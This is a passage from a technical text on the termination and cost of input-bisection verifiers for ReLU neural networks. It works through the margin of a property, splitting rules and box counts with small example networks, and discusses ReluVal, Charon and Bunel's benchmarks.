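Cutting a box can weaken the lower bound, as it does for network A. With the lower line of slope u/(u − l), one pass over the unit square proves A ≥ 0. After a cut at x = 1/2, the neuron's input in the left half ranges from −1 to 1/2, the slope becomes 1/3, and the lower bound on A drops to −1/6. The right half also gives −1/6 (own arithmetic). A verifier can avoid this by giving each box the larger of its own lower bound and its parent's, as *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) does.

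For any tolerance, the theorem guarantees that finitely many bisections bring the computed range of f within that tolerance of the true range. The verifier may still never finish, because a proof of f ≥ 0 needs a lower bound that reaches 0, and the bounds can approach 0 from below without ever reaching it. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that refinement "always converges in finite steps", which a reader can easily mistake for a guarantee of termination.

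Boetius and colleagues include termination in their definition of completeness, then present interval arithmetic with bisection as an example of a complete verifier, with no condition on the margin. For their own verifier, which checks statements about probabilities, they do exclude ties at zero, because converging bounds can't settle them. Converging bounds can't settle ties in their bisection example either. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, use the weaker term δ-complete for input splitting.

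Xiang and colleagues guarantee termination by allowing an inconclusive result. When a box that their algorithm can't prove safe has width ε or less, the algorithm stops and reports "Uncertain". Its only other output is "Safe", so a property that fails by a wide margin gets the same "Uncertain" as one that holds by a narrow margin.

### Margins above and below zero

If the margin v is not zero, bisection can always finish. The proof uses the Lipschitz constant K of f, where the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any coordinate. The values of f at two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most K·r.

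The simplest way to bound f on a box uses nothing else. Every input in a box of width w lies within w/2 of the centre, so f is at least

f(centre) − K·w/2

on the whole box. Entesari and colleagues build their verifier on this bound. They compute an upper limit on K once, with a convex optimisation, and then evaluate the network a single time per box. They measure distance in the ordinary Euclidean way, so their formula has half the box's diagonal in place of w/2.

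If v is positive, then f(centre) is at least v, and the lower bound is at least v − K·w/2. This is positive when w < 2v/K, so every box narrower than 2v/K closes, whether the property is f ≥ 0 or f > 0. Other methods of bounding f change only the constant. With interval arithmetic, for example, the lower bound is at most L·w below the minimum of f on the box, so every box narrower than v/L closes.

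The claim "M is at most 1.1" has margin 0.1. The upper line for the one unstable neuron adds at most w/2 of error to the upper bound on any box of width w, so the bound proves the claim on every box narrower than 0.2. When the search halves both sides in turn, the bound on the corner box at (1, 1) is still too high at width 1/4, where it is 1.125, but proves the claim at width 1/8, where it is 1.0625 (own arithmetic).

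Suppose instead that v is negative, and let x* be an input at which f equals v. Any input closer to x* than |v|/K also has f below 0 and so violates the property. The search can't close a box that contains x*, because every valid lower limit there is at most v. It therefore keeps cutting such boxes, and once one is narrower than |v|/K, any input the verifier samples in it is a counterexample. If the verifier samples the centre, a width below 2|v|/K is enough. The claim "M is at most 0.9" fails with v = −0.1, and at width 1/8 the centres of the corner boxes are counterexamples, with M = 0.9375 (own arithmetic).

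A verifier can also find violations without sampling. The basic search described by Boetius and colleagues reports a violation when the upper bound on f over some box is below 0, since every input in the box is then a counterexample. A small enough box around x* also passes this test.

The order of the search matters only when the margin is negative, because the search then has to reach the box that contains x*. With a positive margin, every branch is finite. Take the claim "M is at most 1" on the wider box where x runs from 0 to 2 and y from 0 to 1. The claim is false, with v = −1. The first sample, at the centre (1, 0.5), finds no counterexample because M is 1 there. The first cut, across the longest side, separates the unit square on the left from the square with x between 1 and 2 on the right. Sampling the centre of the right square, (1.5, 0.5), would refute the claim, since M is 1.5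 there. But a depth-first search that takes the left half first never leaves the unit square, because M ≤ 1 is true and tight there (own arithmetic).

A first-in, first-out list, which Boetius and colleagues specify in their example, avoids this problem. So does picking the box with the lowest lower limit, as Entesari and colleagues do. Some open box always contains x*, so the box this second rule picks always has a lower limit of at most v. Once the boxes it picks are small enough, f is negative throughout each one.

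### A margin of exactly zero

If the margin is zero, some input x* has f(x*) = 0, and at every depth of the search some box contains x*. No valid lower bound on that box can exceed 0, so a search that has to prove f > 0 can never close it and ends only if the verifier happens to evaluate an input where f is exactly 0. A search that has to prove f ≥ 0 can close the box, but only with a lower bound of exactly 0, so the bound must have no error at the minimum.

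Some tight properties meet that requirement at once. If the network's output comes from a ReLU, interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 0 or more on the whole box, and "output ≥ 0" takes one step. M ≤ 1 does not meet it. Consider the corner box in which x and y both run from 1 − w to 1. The neuron's input y − x ranges from −w to w, the upper line is (y − x + w)/2, and

M ≤ x + (y − x + w)/2 = (x + y + w)/2 ≤ 1 + w/2.

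At w = 1 this is the 1.5 from the first pass over the unit square. After ten halvings of each side it is about 1.0005, and it stays above 1 for every w greater than 0. The neuron is unstable every time, because the corner box always contains inputs on both sides of the line y = x. Tuning the upper line doesn't help. A straight line above the ReLU must be at least 0 at −w and at least w at w, so it is at least w/2 at 0, which is the neuron's value before the ReLU at the input (1, 1).

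Cutting x and y unequally doesn't help. If x runs from 1 − p to 1 and y from 1 − q to 1, the limit is 1 + pq/(p + q), which is above 1 whenever p and q are both positive (own arithmetic). Hjort and Rezine work out the case p = 1/2^n, after n cuts of x, and conclude that the limit is still above 1. They base their remark about termination on this. Their printed formula for the excess over 1 has a 1 in the numerator where the upper line gives 1 − a, with a the lower end of y's interval, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. They also attribute the upper line to ReluVal, but ReluVal's printed algorithm replaces an unstable neuron's upper bound with a constant, which is looser and gives 1 + w on the corner box (own arithmetic).

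Each time the verifier splits the corner box into four quarters, it closes three and leaves open the one that touches (1, 1). The search never ends. One box remains open after each split, and its bound gets arbitrarily close to 1.

Whether the search stalls on a tight property depends on details of the bound, such as how distance is measured. If distance is the largest coordinate difference, the centre bound proves M ≤ 1 on the whole unit square without splitting, because K is 1, f is 0.5 at the centre, and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. With Euclidean distance K is still 1, but half the diagonal is 0.707, so the bound is −0.207. On the corner box of width w the bound is −0.207w, which is negative for every w > 0, so the search never ends (own arithmetic).

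The strict claim "M is below 1" is false, and the counterexamples are the inputs with x = 1 or y = 1. The corner box can't close, as before, so the search ends only if the verifier samples a counterexample. By default, ReluVal evaluates the midpoint of each box. A midpoint lies strictly inside its box, so both of its coordinates are below 1 and it is never a counterexample. Random samples from the inside of the box miss the edges with probability 1. A verifier that evaluates corners finds the counterexample (1, 1) on the first box.

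Corner sampling isn't a general cure, however. Fix y at 1/3 in network A, so that it computes |x − 1/3|, and take the claim |x − 1/3| > 0 for x between 0 and 1. It fails at one input, x = 1/3. Repeated halving of [0, 1] only ever produces endpoints and midpoints of the form k/2^n with whole numbers k and n, and 1/3 is not of that form. In exact arithmetic no midpoint or endpoint will ever equal it. The boxes that contain 1/3 run like this (own arithmetic, with the lower line of slope u/(u − l)):

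| Box for x | Midpoint | f at the midpoint | Lower limit on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1/2 | 1/6 | −1/9 |
| [0, 1/2] | 1/4 | 1/12 | −1/18 |
| [1/4, 1/2] | 3/8 | 1/24 | −1/36 |
| [1/4, 3/8] | 5/16 | 1/48 | −1/72 |

The values in both right-hand columns halve at every step and never reach 0. The point 1/3 always divides its box in the ratio 1 to 2 or 2 to 1, so the lower limit is always −1/9 of the box's width. Bisection with this choice of line therefore never proves the true claim |x − 1/3| ≥ 0 either. A lower line of slope 1/2 proves it in one pass, but no choice of line finds the counterexample to the strict claim |x − 1/3| > 0. Splitting on the neuron's phase finds it immediately, because the two phases meet at x = 1/3 and an LP for either phase returns that point.

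Boetius and colleagues can tolerate such an undecided box because they verify claims about probability, for example that at least 99% of the inputs satisfy the property. For M ≤ 1 with uniformly distributed inputs, the only unproved region is the corner square, which covers w² of the unit square. That is 1.6% at width 1/8 and 0.4% at width 1/16, so the 99% claim is proved at width 1/16 (own arithmetic). Their only assumption about f is that f = 0 has probability zero, and M meets it because the edges of the square have no area. The probability must also differ from its threshold. The verifier could not prove that 100% of the inputs satisfy M ≤ 1, because the proved share would approach 100% without reaching it.

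### Every coordinate must keep being cut

The proofs for positive and negative margins assume that boxes become narrow, where the width of a box is its longest side. So the search has to keep cutting every coordinate along every branch that doesn't close. Otherwise it can run forever, even on a property with a large margin.

The claim A + 0.1 ≥ 0 holds on the unit square with margin 0.1, but input bisection never proves it if the splitting rule only halves x. Each box has x between a and b and y between 0 and 1, so the neuron's input x − y ranges from a − 1 to b. A lower line of slope 0 gives A ≥ −b, and one of slope 1 gives A ≥ a − 1. After the first cut, there is always a box with b = 1/2. The better lower bound on A for that box is −0.5, which gives a lower bound of −0.4 on f, however narrow the box is. Similarly, no box between x = 0.1 and x = 0.9 can be verified. Sampling can't end the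 search either, because the property is true and so has no counterexample to find (own arithmetic).

With a better lower line, of slope u/(u − l), the boxes near x = 1/2 close, but the search stalls near x = 1/4, where the lower bound on f settles at −0.025. If the rule halves the two coordinates in turn, the search finishes even with the crude slopes of 0 and 1. On a square of side w the lower bound on A is at least −w, so every square of side 1/16 closes (own arithmetic).

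The safest rule is to cut the longest side, as Entesari and colleagues do. A side stays uncut only while another side is at least as long, and the cuts shorten the other sides until it is cut too. Boetius and colleagues prove that this rule satisfies a condition they call dimension alternation, which requires that repeated splitting eventually shortens a box in every coordinate where it has nonzero length.

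Read literally, this condition is too weak. It requires only one shorter box among the descendants, whereas the proof uses the fact that all remaining boxes shrink to a point. Consider a rule that halves x whenever the box touches the line x = 1/2, and otherwise cuts the longest side. Cutting a box on that line soon produces a box away from it, which the rule then cuts in both directions, so the condition holds. But the boxes that touch the line keep their full height forever, and on A + 0.1 ≥ 0 these are the boxes stuck at −0.4 (own arithmetic). The proof needs every infinite branch to cut every coordinate infinitely often. Cutting the longest side also satisfies this stronger condition.

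In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues used a variant of a rule by Bunel and colleagues, which estimates with interval arithmetic how much each possible cut would improve the bounds and picks the best. It performed better than the longest-side rule, but they say their completeness theorem does not cover it. They restore the guarantee by cutting the longest side at every k-th level of the tree and using the estimate at all other levels, and they report performance comparable to that of the estimate alone.

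ReluVal's rule scores each coordinate by its length times its largest absolute derivative, and it is in effect fair to every coordinate of a ReLU network. The verifier computes the derivative bound from the neurons' phases, each of which contributes 0, 1 or the range from 0 to 1, so the bound can take only finitely many values. A nonzero bound therefore stays above some fixed positive number, and the verifier splits the coordinate once the others are short enough. If the bound is 0, the output doesn't depend on that coordinate inside the box, and the verifier can fix the coordinate at any value (own arithmetic).

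The pseudocode in the ReluVal paper doesn't quite match this rule, because it multiplies the length by the upper end of the derivative's range, where the formula in the text uses the absolute value. A coordinate whose derivative lies between −1 and 0 would score 0, however strongly it affects the output, and the search might never cut it. Anyone implementing the rule should follow the formula.

### Replacing an interval by its endpoints

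ReluVal's second use of derivatives can settle some tight properties that bisection alone can't. If the derivative of the output in some coordinate has the same sign throughout a box, the output is largest at one end of that coordinate's interval and smallest at the other. An input in between can then violate the property only if one of the two ends does, so the verifier can replace the interval by its two endpoints and never has to cut that coordinate again.

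A backward pass through the network computes the ranges of the derivatives. An active neuron passes a derivative on unchanged, an inactive one replaces it by 0, and an unstable one multiplies it by the range [0, 1]. For M = x + ReLU(y − x) on the unit square, the derivative in x lies in 1 − [0, 1] = [0, 1], and the derivative in y also lies in [0, 1].

Whether the test settles M ≤ 1 at the root depends on how the code treats zero. Wang and colleagues require a derivative that is "always positive or negative". Under the strict reading, a range that includes 0 fails the test. The corner box contains an unstable neuron at every width, so its derivative ranges are always [0, 1], the test never applies there, and the search continues as before.

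But the test is still sound when the derivative can be 0. If the derivative is never negative, M can't decrease as x grows, so its largest value over the interval is at the upper end. With the comparison "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0", the test applies to both coordinates at the root, and the maximum of M must be at (1, 1). Evaluating M there gives 1, which proves M ≤ 1 and refutes M < 1 (own arithmetic). Hjort and Rezine's calculation for M uses bound propagation without this test, so it shows only that plain bisection stalls on the network. Whether ReluVal itself stalls there depends on which comparison its code uses.

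The test works only when a function is monotone and the computed derivative ranges show it. A falls and then rises along any line across its diagonal, so its derivative in x has the range 2·[0, 1] − 1 = [−1, 1] on every box that the diagonal crosses. The claims about |x − 1/3| stay open for the same reason. The test also fails for M if the network computes it with two copies of the neuron, as x + 2·ReLU(y − x) − ReLU(y − x). The output is still max(x, y), but the backward pass treats the two copies as independent and returns [−1, 2] for both derivatives. The limit on the corner box is then at least 1 + w, twice as far above 1 as before, and bisection never closes it (own arithmetic).

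## How many boxes bisection needs as the margin shrinks

Every box closes once it is narrower than some width w proportional to the margin, so bisection ends whenever the margin is positive. The running time depends on how many wider boxes bisection has to split. If no box closed before reaching width w, a network with d inputs would need about (1/w)^d boxes.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) proves that bisection needs at most on the order of (1/δ)^d boxes to bring the upper and lower limits on the minimum of f within δ of each other. The search cuts the longest side of a box and bounds f using its value at the centre and a Lipschitz constant. The paper studies smooth networks that certify the stability of a controlled system, but the proof uses only the Lipschitz constant, so it also covers ReLU networks.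 For the claim "M is at most 1 + m" on the unit square, with δ = m, the formula gives an upper limit of 65,535 boxes at m = 0.01 and 4.4 trillion at m = 0.000001 (own arithmetic). Linear bound propagation needs 25 and 77 boxes.

### Three more boxes per level

Boxes are easiest to count with four-way splits, which halve both sides of a box at once. After k levels of splitting, every box is a square of side w = 1/2^k whose lower left corner (a, b) has coordinates that are multiples of w. A verifier that cuts one side at a time makes at most six new boxes where a four-way split makes four, so its box count grows at the same rate.

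Take the claim M ≤ 1 + m. If a and b differ, the square lies entirely on one side of the line y = x, the neuron is stable, and the bound on M is exact and at most 1. If a = b, the upper line gives, by the same steps as for the corner box earlier,

M ≤ (x + y + w)/2 ≤ a + 3w/2.

A square on the diagonal that doesn't touch the corner (1, 1) has a ≤ 1 − 2w, so its limit is at most 1 − w/2 and it closes. Only the square at (1, 1) can stay open. Its limit is 1 + w/2, so it closes when w ≤ 2m.

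Each level therefore closes three squares and splits one, so a search of k levels ends with 3k + 1 leaves, where k is the smallest whole number with 1/2^k ≤ 2m. For m = 0.01, k is 6 and there are 19 leaves; for m = 0.000001, k is 19 and there are 58. Adding the k split squares gives the totals of 25 and 77 (own arithmetic), so making the margin ten thousand times smaller takes about three times as much work.

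A looser bound hardly matters here. The constant upper limit in ReluVal's printed algorithm gives a bound of 1 + w on the corner square instead of 1 + w/2, so bisection goes one level deeper and produces 22 and 61 leaves (own arithmetic).

### Twice as many boxes per level

Suppose the verifier must prove A + m ≥ 0 and bounds the ReLU from below by a fixed line of slope 0 or 1. On squares off the diagonal, the neuron is again stable and the bound is exact, so those squares are verified. On a diagonal square of width w, x − y ranges from −w to w, and either line gives A ≥ −w. Every diagonal square must therefore be split until w ≤ m.

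There are 2^k squares on the diagonal at level k. Each of them, when split, produces two squares on the diagonal and two off it, which close. The leaves are therefore the 2^k diagonal squares of the last level plus 2(1 + 2 + … + 2^(k−1)) = 2·2^k − 2 squares that closed earlier, which makes

3·2^k − 2.

For m = 0.01, k is 7 and there are 382 leaves. For m = 0.000001, k is 20 and there are 3,145,726 (own arithmetic). The same reduction in the margin now multiplies the work by about 8,000. ReLU splitting with an LP at each leaf needs two leaves for either margin.

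### What a better lower line can save

A verifier can avoid all of those 3,145,726 boxes by using a lower line of slope 1/2, which proves A ≥ 0 at the root and therefore A + m ≥ 0 for every m ≥ 0. It can find that slope by gradient ascent on the bound. An LP finds the slope implicitly if it constrains the neuron's output to be at least 0 and at least the neuron's input, because these two constraints together are as strong as the best line between them. Bunel and colleagues use LP bounds with both constraints, but they choose where to split with a faster formula from Wong and Kolter, which fixes the slope at u/(u − l).

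That fixed slope is 1/2 on the diagonal squares only because the neuron's input there runs from −w to w. The claim |x − y − 1/3| + m ≥ 0 shifts the crease so that it misses the corners of the grid. In every square that the crease crosses, zero divides the range of the neuron's input in the ratio 1 to 2 or 1 to 5, and the slope u/(u − l) gives a lower bound of −2w/9 on the absolute value. With that slope, the search ends with 124 leaves at m = 0.01 and 1,048,573 at m = 0.000001, while slope 1/2 still proves the claim at the root (own arithmetic).

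Tuning the lower slopes doesn't reduce the error from the upper line, which is already as tight as possible. The two-copy form of A, 3·ReLU(z) − ReLU(z) − z with z = x − y, needs an upper line for the copy with the minus sign. On a diagonal square, the best slope gives a lower bound of −w/2, while slopes of 0 and 1 each give −2w. The optimised slope saves two levels, which reduces the leaves from 766 to 190 at the larger margin and from 6,291,454 to 1,572,862 at the smaller one (own arithmetic). The number of boxes still doubles each time the margin halves.

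### Which inputs keep boxes open

The tight set, meaning the inputs at which f takes its smallest value, can't alone explain the gap between M and A, where one count grows by three boxes per level and the other doubles. The tight set is one-dimensional in both cases. For A it is the diagonal, and for M ≤ 1 + m it is the whole top and right edges of the square, where max(x, y) = 1.

The number of squares also depends on the bound, because linear bound propagation is exact on any square where the neuron is stable. A square can therefore stay open only if it lies near the tight set and the line y = x crosses it. For M, the two edges meet that line only at (1, 1). For A, the tight set and the line are the same.

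Other bounds on M confirm this. Because of the dependency problem, interval arithmetic gives 1 + w on every square along the top edge, including those where the neuron is stable. All 2^k squares along that edge stay open until w ≤ m, and the search ends with 382 and 3,145,726 leaves, the same as for A with a fixed slope. The centre bound of Entesari and colleagues, with Euclidean distance, is off by about 0.207w on every square that touches either edge, and the search ends with 172 and 1,572,805 leaves.

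| Claim | Bound | Leaves, m = 0.01 | Leaves, m = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M ≤ 1 + m | straight upper line | 19 | 58 |
| M ≤ 1 + m | centre bound, Euclidean distance | 172 | 1,572,805 |
| M ≤ 1 + m | interval arithmetic | 382 | 3,145,726 |
| A + m ≥ 0 | lower slope 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| A + m ≥ 0, two copies of the neuron | best lower slope | 190 | 1,572,862 |
| A + m ≥ 0 | lower slope 0 or 1 | 382 | 3,145,726 |

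(All counts are own arithmetic, with four-way splits.)

The general rule follows from two facts. The bound on a box of width w is off by at most c·w for some constant c, and a piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces rises at a rate of at least some fixed s as the input moves away from the function's tight set. A box farther than c·w/s from the tight set therefore has a positive lower bound and closes. The open boxes of width w all lie within that distance, in a band that narrows in proportion to w. If the bound is exact wherever the neurons are stable, the open boxes must also touch a surface where some neuron switches phase.

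Let p be the dimension of the part of the tight set that lies on such surfaces. Covering it with boxes of width w takes a number of boxes proportional to (1/w)^p, and the search can stop at a width proportional to m. If p is 0, each level has at most a fixed number of open boxes, so the total grows at most like log(1/m). If p is 1 or more, the last level largely determines the total, which grows at most like (1/m)^p. For a bound with errors everywhere, such as the centre bound, p is the dimension of the whole tight set. These are upper limits, and a well-chosen line can need fewer boxes, as slope 1/2 does for A (own arithmetic).

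The number of boxes may also not depend on the margin. If the input box is widened so that x runs from 0 to 2, with y still between 0 and 1, and the claim is M ≤ 2 + m, then the tight set is the edge x = 2, which the line y = x does not meet inside the box. One cut at x = 1 proves the claim for every m, including zero. On the right M equals x, which is at most 2, and on the left the upper line bounds M by 1.5 (own arithmetic).

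The number of boxes grows quickly in higher dimensions. For the four-input claim |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + m ≥ 0 with fixed lower lines, the tight set has dimension 2, and a box of width w on both diagonals gets a lower bound of m − 2w. Bisection then needs at least 65,536 boxes for m = 0.01 and 4.4 trillion for m = 0.000001 (own arithmetic). ReLU splitting needs at most four leaves because the network has only two ReLU neurons.

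### Nearly flat directions and false properties

In a network without special structure, the minimum usually lies at a single point, because a linear function on a polytope is constant along an edge only by coincidence. Trained networks may therefore follow the logarithmic law, but perhaps only at margins too small to matter in practice, because f can rise very slowly from the minimum in some direction.

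Suppose we add a slight slope to A, so that the claim is A + 0.001·x + m ≥ 0, and use a lower line of slope 1. The tight set is now the single point (0, 0). A diagonal square that starts at a has the limit m + 0.001·a − w, so squares further from the origin close a little earlier. This makes no difference at m = 0.01, where the search still ends with 382 leaves. At m = 0.000001 it ends with 29,935 leaves instead of 3,145,726, and each further halving of the margin adds about 3,000 (own arithmetic). Down to a margin of roughly 0.001, the search behaves as if the tight set were a line. A user who extrapolates from a few large margins could therefore overestimate the number of leaves a hundredfold, or underestimate it if the tight set is a line and the test happened to stop early.

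A large tight set makes a false property easier to refute. The claim "A is at least 0.000001" fails along the whole diagonal, so the first sample, at the centre (0.5, 0.5), refutes it. "M is at most 0.999999" fails only in thin strips along the top and right edges. A search that samples centres and always splits the square with the highest upper bound on M finds a counterexample after 19 levels and 77 boxes, the same number it needs to prove the true claim with a margin of 0.000001 (own arithmetic).

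### The cluster problem in global optimisation

Researchers in global optimisation knew of this difficulty long before neural network verifiers used bisection. A branch-and-bound search for the minimum of a function stops when its upper and lower bounds on the minimum differ by less than a tolerance ε. To close the boxes around the minimum, it has to show that the function never falls more than ε below the best value found so far. The tolerance therefore plays the same role as the margin of a true property.

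Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2014), in *The cluster problem revisited*, describe how such searches can visit a very large number of boxes near the minimum before they stop. The name "cluster problem" goes back to a 1994 paper by Du and Kearfott. The 2014 paper confirms the earlier finding that the number of boxes depends exponentially on the tolerance unless the bounds have at least second-order convergence, meaning that their error shrinks like w², so halving the box's width divides the error by four.

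ReLU verifiers have only first-order convergence, because the straight line over an unstable ReLU has an error proportional to w. The first-order bound on M still gives logarithmic growth.

The number of boxes depends on how fast the function rises from its minimum. A smooth function with its minimum inside the region normally rises like r², where r is the distance from the minimum. With an error of c·w, boxes then stay open out to a distance proportional to √w. Covering that neighbourhood takes about (1/√w)^d boxes, and since the final width is proportional to ε, the total grows like (1/ε)^(d/2). With an error of c·w², boxes stay open only out to a distance proportional to w, so the number per level is fixed. A ReLU network rises in proportion to r around an isolated minimum, so an error of c·w is enough to keep the number per level fixed there (own arithmetic).

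This exception has a counterpart in later work on constrained problems. *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization* (Kannan and Barton, 2017) extends the analysis to these problems, where boxes can also cluster in nearly feasible regions. A conference abstract with the same title states conditions under which first-order convergence suffices. Constraints matter for verification because the minimum often lies on the border of the input box, as it does for M, and even a smooth function can rise linearly there.

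These theorems don't carry over to ReLU networks without checking their conditions. The quadratic estimate above assumes a smooth function with an isolated minimum, but a ReLU network is smooth only inside each linear piece, and its minimum is only sometimes isolated. The method of counting boxes around the minimum, which produced the exponent p, still applies.

Wechsung and colleagues add that the constant in front of the error matters. If it is below a certain threshold, a second-order bound can avoid the cluster problem completely, so two bounds of the same order can behave very differently. A first-order version of this effect occurs in M. Switching the centre bound from the largest coordinate difference to Euclidean distance raises its error term from 0.5w to 0.707w and increases the number of leaves at the smaller margin from one to more than 1.5 million.

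Wei and colleagues get second-order convergence by using the gradient at the centre of the box and a bound on the second derivatives, and report that this greatly reduces verification time. The method needs activation functions with continuous derivatives. A ReLU has no second derivative at zero, and the boxes around zero are the ones that stay open.

### Benchmarks with a margin set by design

Bunel and colleagues built two synthetic benchmarks with adjustable margins. One of them, PCAMNIST, uses images of handwritten digits, reduced to their first few principal components (the directions in which the images vary most). A network learns to classify each digit as even or odd. The property is that no input makes the "odd" score exceed the "even" score by more than a chosen amount, and changing that amount changes the margin without retraining the network.

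The base case has 10 inputs, four layers of 25 hidden units and a margin of +1000. Each of the other problems changes one parameter. The number of inputs ranges from 5 to 784, the width from 10 to 100 and the depth from 2 to 7 layers. The margin takes twelve values between −10,000 and +10,000, of which −1 and +1 are the closest to zero. That makes 27 problems, each with a time limit of two hours.

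Almost every solver slowed down at small margins, on both true and false properties. In their first paper, which uses the same benchmark, Bunel and colleagues report that no solver solved more than half of the problems. They interpret the similar trends across solvers as a sign that hard properties are inherently hard, not just hard for one solver, but they warn against generalising from 27 networks. They plot the run times without tabulating them, and they don't say whether the time grew like log(1/m) or like a power of 1/m.

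Solvers can have similar curves even though the margin affects them differently. The number of boxes bisection needs has no upper bound that holds for all margins. ReLU splitting needs at most 2^N leaves for N unstable neurons, whatever the margin, but a solver with a two-hour limit never gets close to that many on a network with 75 or more hidden neurons. Even far below this bound, a small margin slows ReLU splitting, because fewer subproblems close before the search has fixed most of the phases.

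Margins are also not comparable between networks. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 multiplies both the margin and the errors of the bounds by 10, so the number of boxes stays the same. That number depends on the margin relative to c·W, where W is the width of the original input box and c is the constant in the error of the bound.

The second benchmark, TwinStream, isolates the difficulty better. Each network consists of two streams with identical random weights and identical inputs. The last layer subtracts one stream from the other and adds a constant margin m, so the output equals m everywhere. The 81 networks cover every combination of three input sizes (5, 10 and 25), three depths, three widths and three margins, and all of them satisfy the property "output > 0". Bunel and colleagues list the margins as 1e2, 1 and 10. The odd order suggests that the first is missing a minus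 sign and should be 1e-2, or 0.01.

Because f is constant, the tight set is the entire input box. A verifier that bounds the two streams with separate lines loses their cancellation. In the simplest case, ReLU(z) − ReLU(z) + m with z = x − y on the unit square, its lower bound is m − w/2 on every diagonal square. It therefore needs 190 leaves at m = 0.01 and 1,572,862 at m = 0.000001, as many as for the two-copy form of A. In general, the open boxes lie along the surfaces where neurons switch phase, which have one dimension fewer than the input. The exponent p can therefore be 4, 9 or 24 for the three input sizes, and a margin ten times smaller can multiply the number of boxes by 10^4, 10^9 or 10^24 (own arithmetic).

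The measurements, though limited, agree with this. The two solvers that bisect the input, one cutting the longest side and the other choosing the side with the best estimated bounds, did worst on TwinStream, although the networks are small. The best method encoded the problem as a mixed integer program, with a 0-1 variable for the phase of each unstable neuron, and left the search to a commercial solver. Bunel and colleagues conclude that ReLU splitting is preferable when the neurons of a layer are highly correlated.

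Some solvers that split phases did poorly. One recomputed all its bounds with LPs at every step, which was too slow. Another chose neurons with a score that assumes fixing one leaves the others unchanged, but in twin streams, fixing a neuron also determines the phase of its twin. A version that recomputed only one layer's bounds with LPs did better than both. Reluplex reported counterexamples for several networks, although none exist. The text compares the solvers over all 81 networks together, so it supports the ranking but not an exponent.

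How much growth in the number of boxes a solver can handle depends on how long each bound takes to compute. On a sample of ACAS Xu properties, the solver that cuts the longest side took 2.11 seconds per box on average, which allows about 3,400 boxes in two hours. At that speed, the corner search for M could run for 850 levels, while a search whose open boxes double at every level would run out of time during the tenth level (own arithmetic).

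## Recognising a stalled search and settling it with a tolerance

A bisecting verifier that has run for an hour may be one level of splitting away from a proof, or it may never finish. The margin is unknown, but the user can usually estimate it from the verifier's records of the open boxes, their lower bounds, and the values of f at the inputs tried so far. If the estimate is zero, more time probably won't help, and the user has to change what counts as an answer.

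### Signs of a stalled search

When the margin is zero, the number of open boxes never falls to zero. The boxes gather around a fixed point, as for M ≤ 1, or along a surface, as for A ≥ 0 with a lower line of slope 0 or 1.

The lower bound also approaches zero at a steady rate. On M ≤ 1, its shortfall (how far the lowest lower bound is below 0) is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 at the first three levels. The sampled values approach zero from the safe side, with f at the centre of the corner square equal to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, halving each time (own arithmetic).

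A search with a tiny positive margin shows the same signs as a stalled one until its boxes are narrow enough to close, so the signs alone aren't enough to tell a slow search from a stalled one.

A shortfall that stops shrinking suggests that the splitting rule neglects a coordinate, like the rule that halves only x on A + 0.1 ≥ 0. The lowest bound there stays at −0.4 although no sample is below 0.1, so the property may still hold by a wide margin.

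### Extrapolating the margin

Let b_k be the lowest lower bound on f at level k, where each level halves every side of a box. Suppose the bound's error is proportional to the width of the box. Then b_k = v − e/2^k, where v is the margin and e is the error on the whole input box. One level later the error is half as large, so

2·b_(k+1) − b_k = v.

Numerical analysts call this trick Richardson extrapolation. On the example claims it needs only two levels (own arithmetic):

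| Claim | b_0 | b_1 | b_2 | 2·b_1 − b_0 | 2·b_2 − b_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M ≤ 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| M ≤ 1.01 | −0.49 | −0.24 | −0.115 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| M ≤ 0.99 | −0.51 | −0.26 | −0.135 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The estimate also predicts how long the search will take. For M ≤ 1.01, the error at the root is 0.01 − (−0.49) = 0.5, and the corner square closes once 0.5/2^k is at most 0.01, which happens at level 6. For M ≤ 1, the corner square never closes. For M ≤ 0.99, the estimate is negative, which suggests looking for a counterexample near the open boxes. The centre of the corner square is first a counterexample at level 6 (own arithmetic).

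The formula applies to bounds on boxes of the same shape, so a verifier that cuts one side at a time must compare bounds a full round of cuts apart. On M ≤ 1, the bounds after successive single cuts are −1/2, −1/3 and −1/4. Putting neighbouring values into the formula gives −1/6 both times, which wrongly suggests a clear violation (own arithmetic).

Even with full rounds, one estimate is not enough. An example is the claim |x − 1/3| ≥ 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, with a lower line fixed at slope 1. The successive bounds are −1/3, −1/3, −1/12 and −1/12, because 1/3 lies alternately nearer the left and the right end of its box. The estimates are −1/3, 1/6 and −1/12. Anyone who stopped at 1/6 would expect a proof, but the search never finds one. Only from the shrinking size of the estimates can one tell that the margin is zero (own arithmetic).

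A steady run of estimates can also mislead. The network A + ReLU(0.001 − A) computes the larger of A and 0.001, so f ≥ 0 holds with margin 0.001. Suppose the verifier uses slope 1 under the neuron inside A and slope 0 under the outer one. While the diagonal squares are wider than 0.001, the outer neuron is unstable and adds nothing to the lower bound, so the bound is −w, as for A alone, and every estimate from levels 0 to 9 is 0. At level 10 the squares are narrower than 0.001, the outer neuron is active, the two copies of A cancel, and every open square closes (own arithmetic). The extrapolation is therefore evidence about the margin, not a proof, because a network can change slope on a scale smaller than any box the search has reached.

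### Charon: accepting a near miss

Charon, built by Anderson and colleagues, searches for proofs and counterexamples together. On each box it first runs a gradient-based attack, which returns the input x* with the lowest value of f it can find. If f(x*) ≤ 0, Charon reports x* as a counterexample. Otherwise a learned policy picks an analysis based on either intervals or zonotopes (centrally symmetric polytopes), and Charon uses it to try to prove the property on the box. If that fails, Charon cuts the box in two and repeats the procedure on each half.

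Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this loop may never end. Gradient descent can miss the minimum even on a very small box. An attack that always found the true minimum would make the loop end, but they point out that it would also decide every property by itself. Their remedy is to change one comparison so that Charon accepts x* if f(x*) ≤ δ, where δ is a small positive number.

They prove that the changed algorithm always terminates under two assumptions. The diameter of a set here is the largest Euclidean distance between two of its points.

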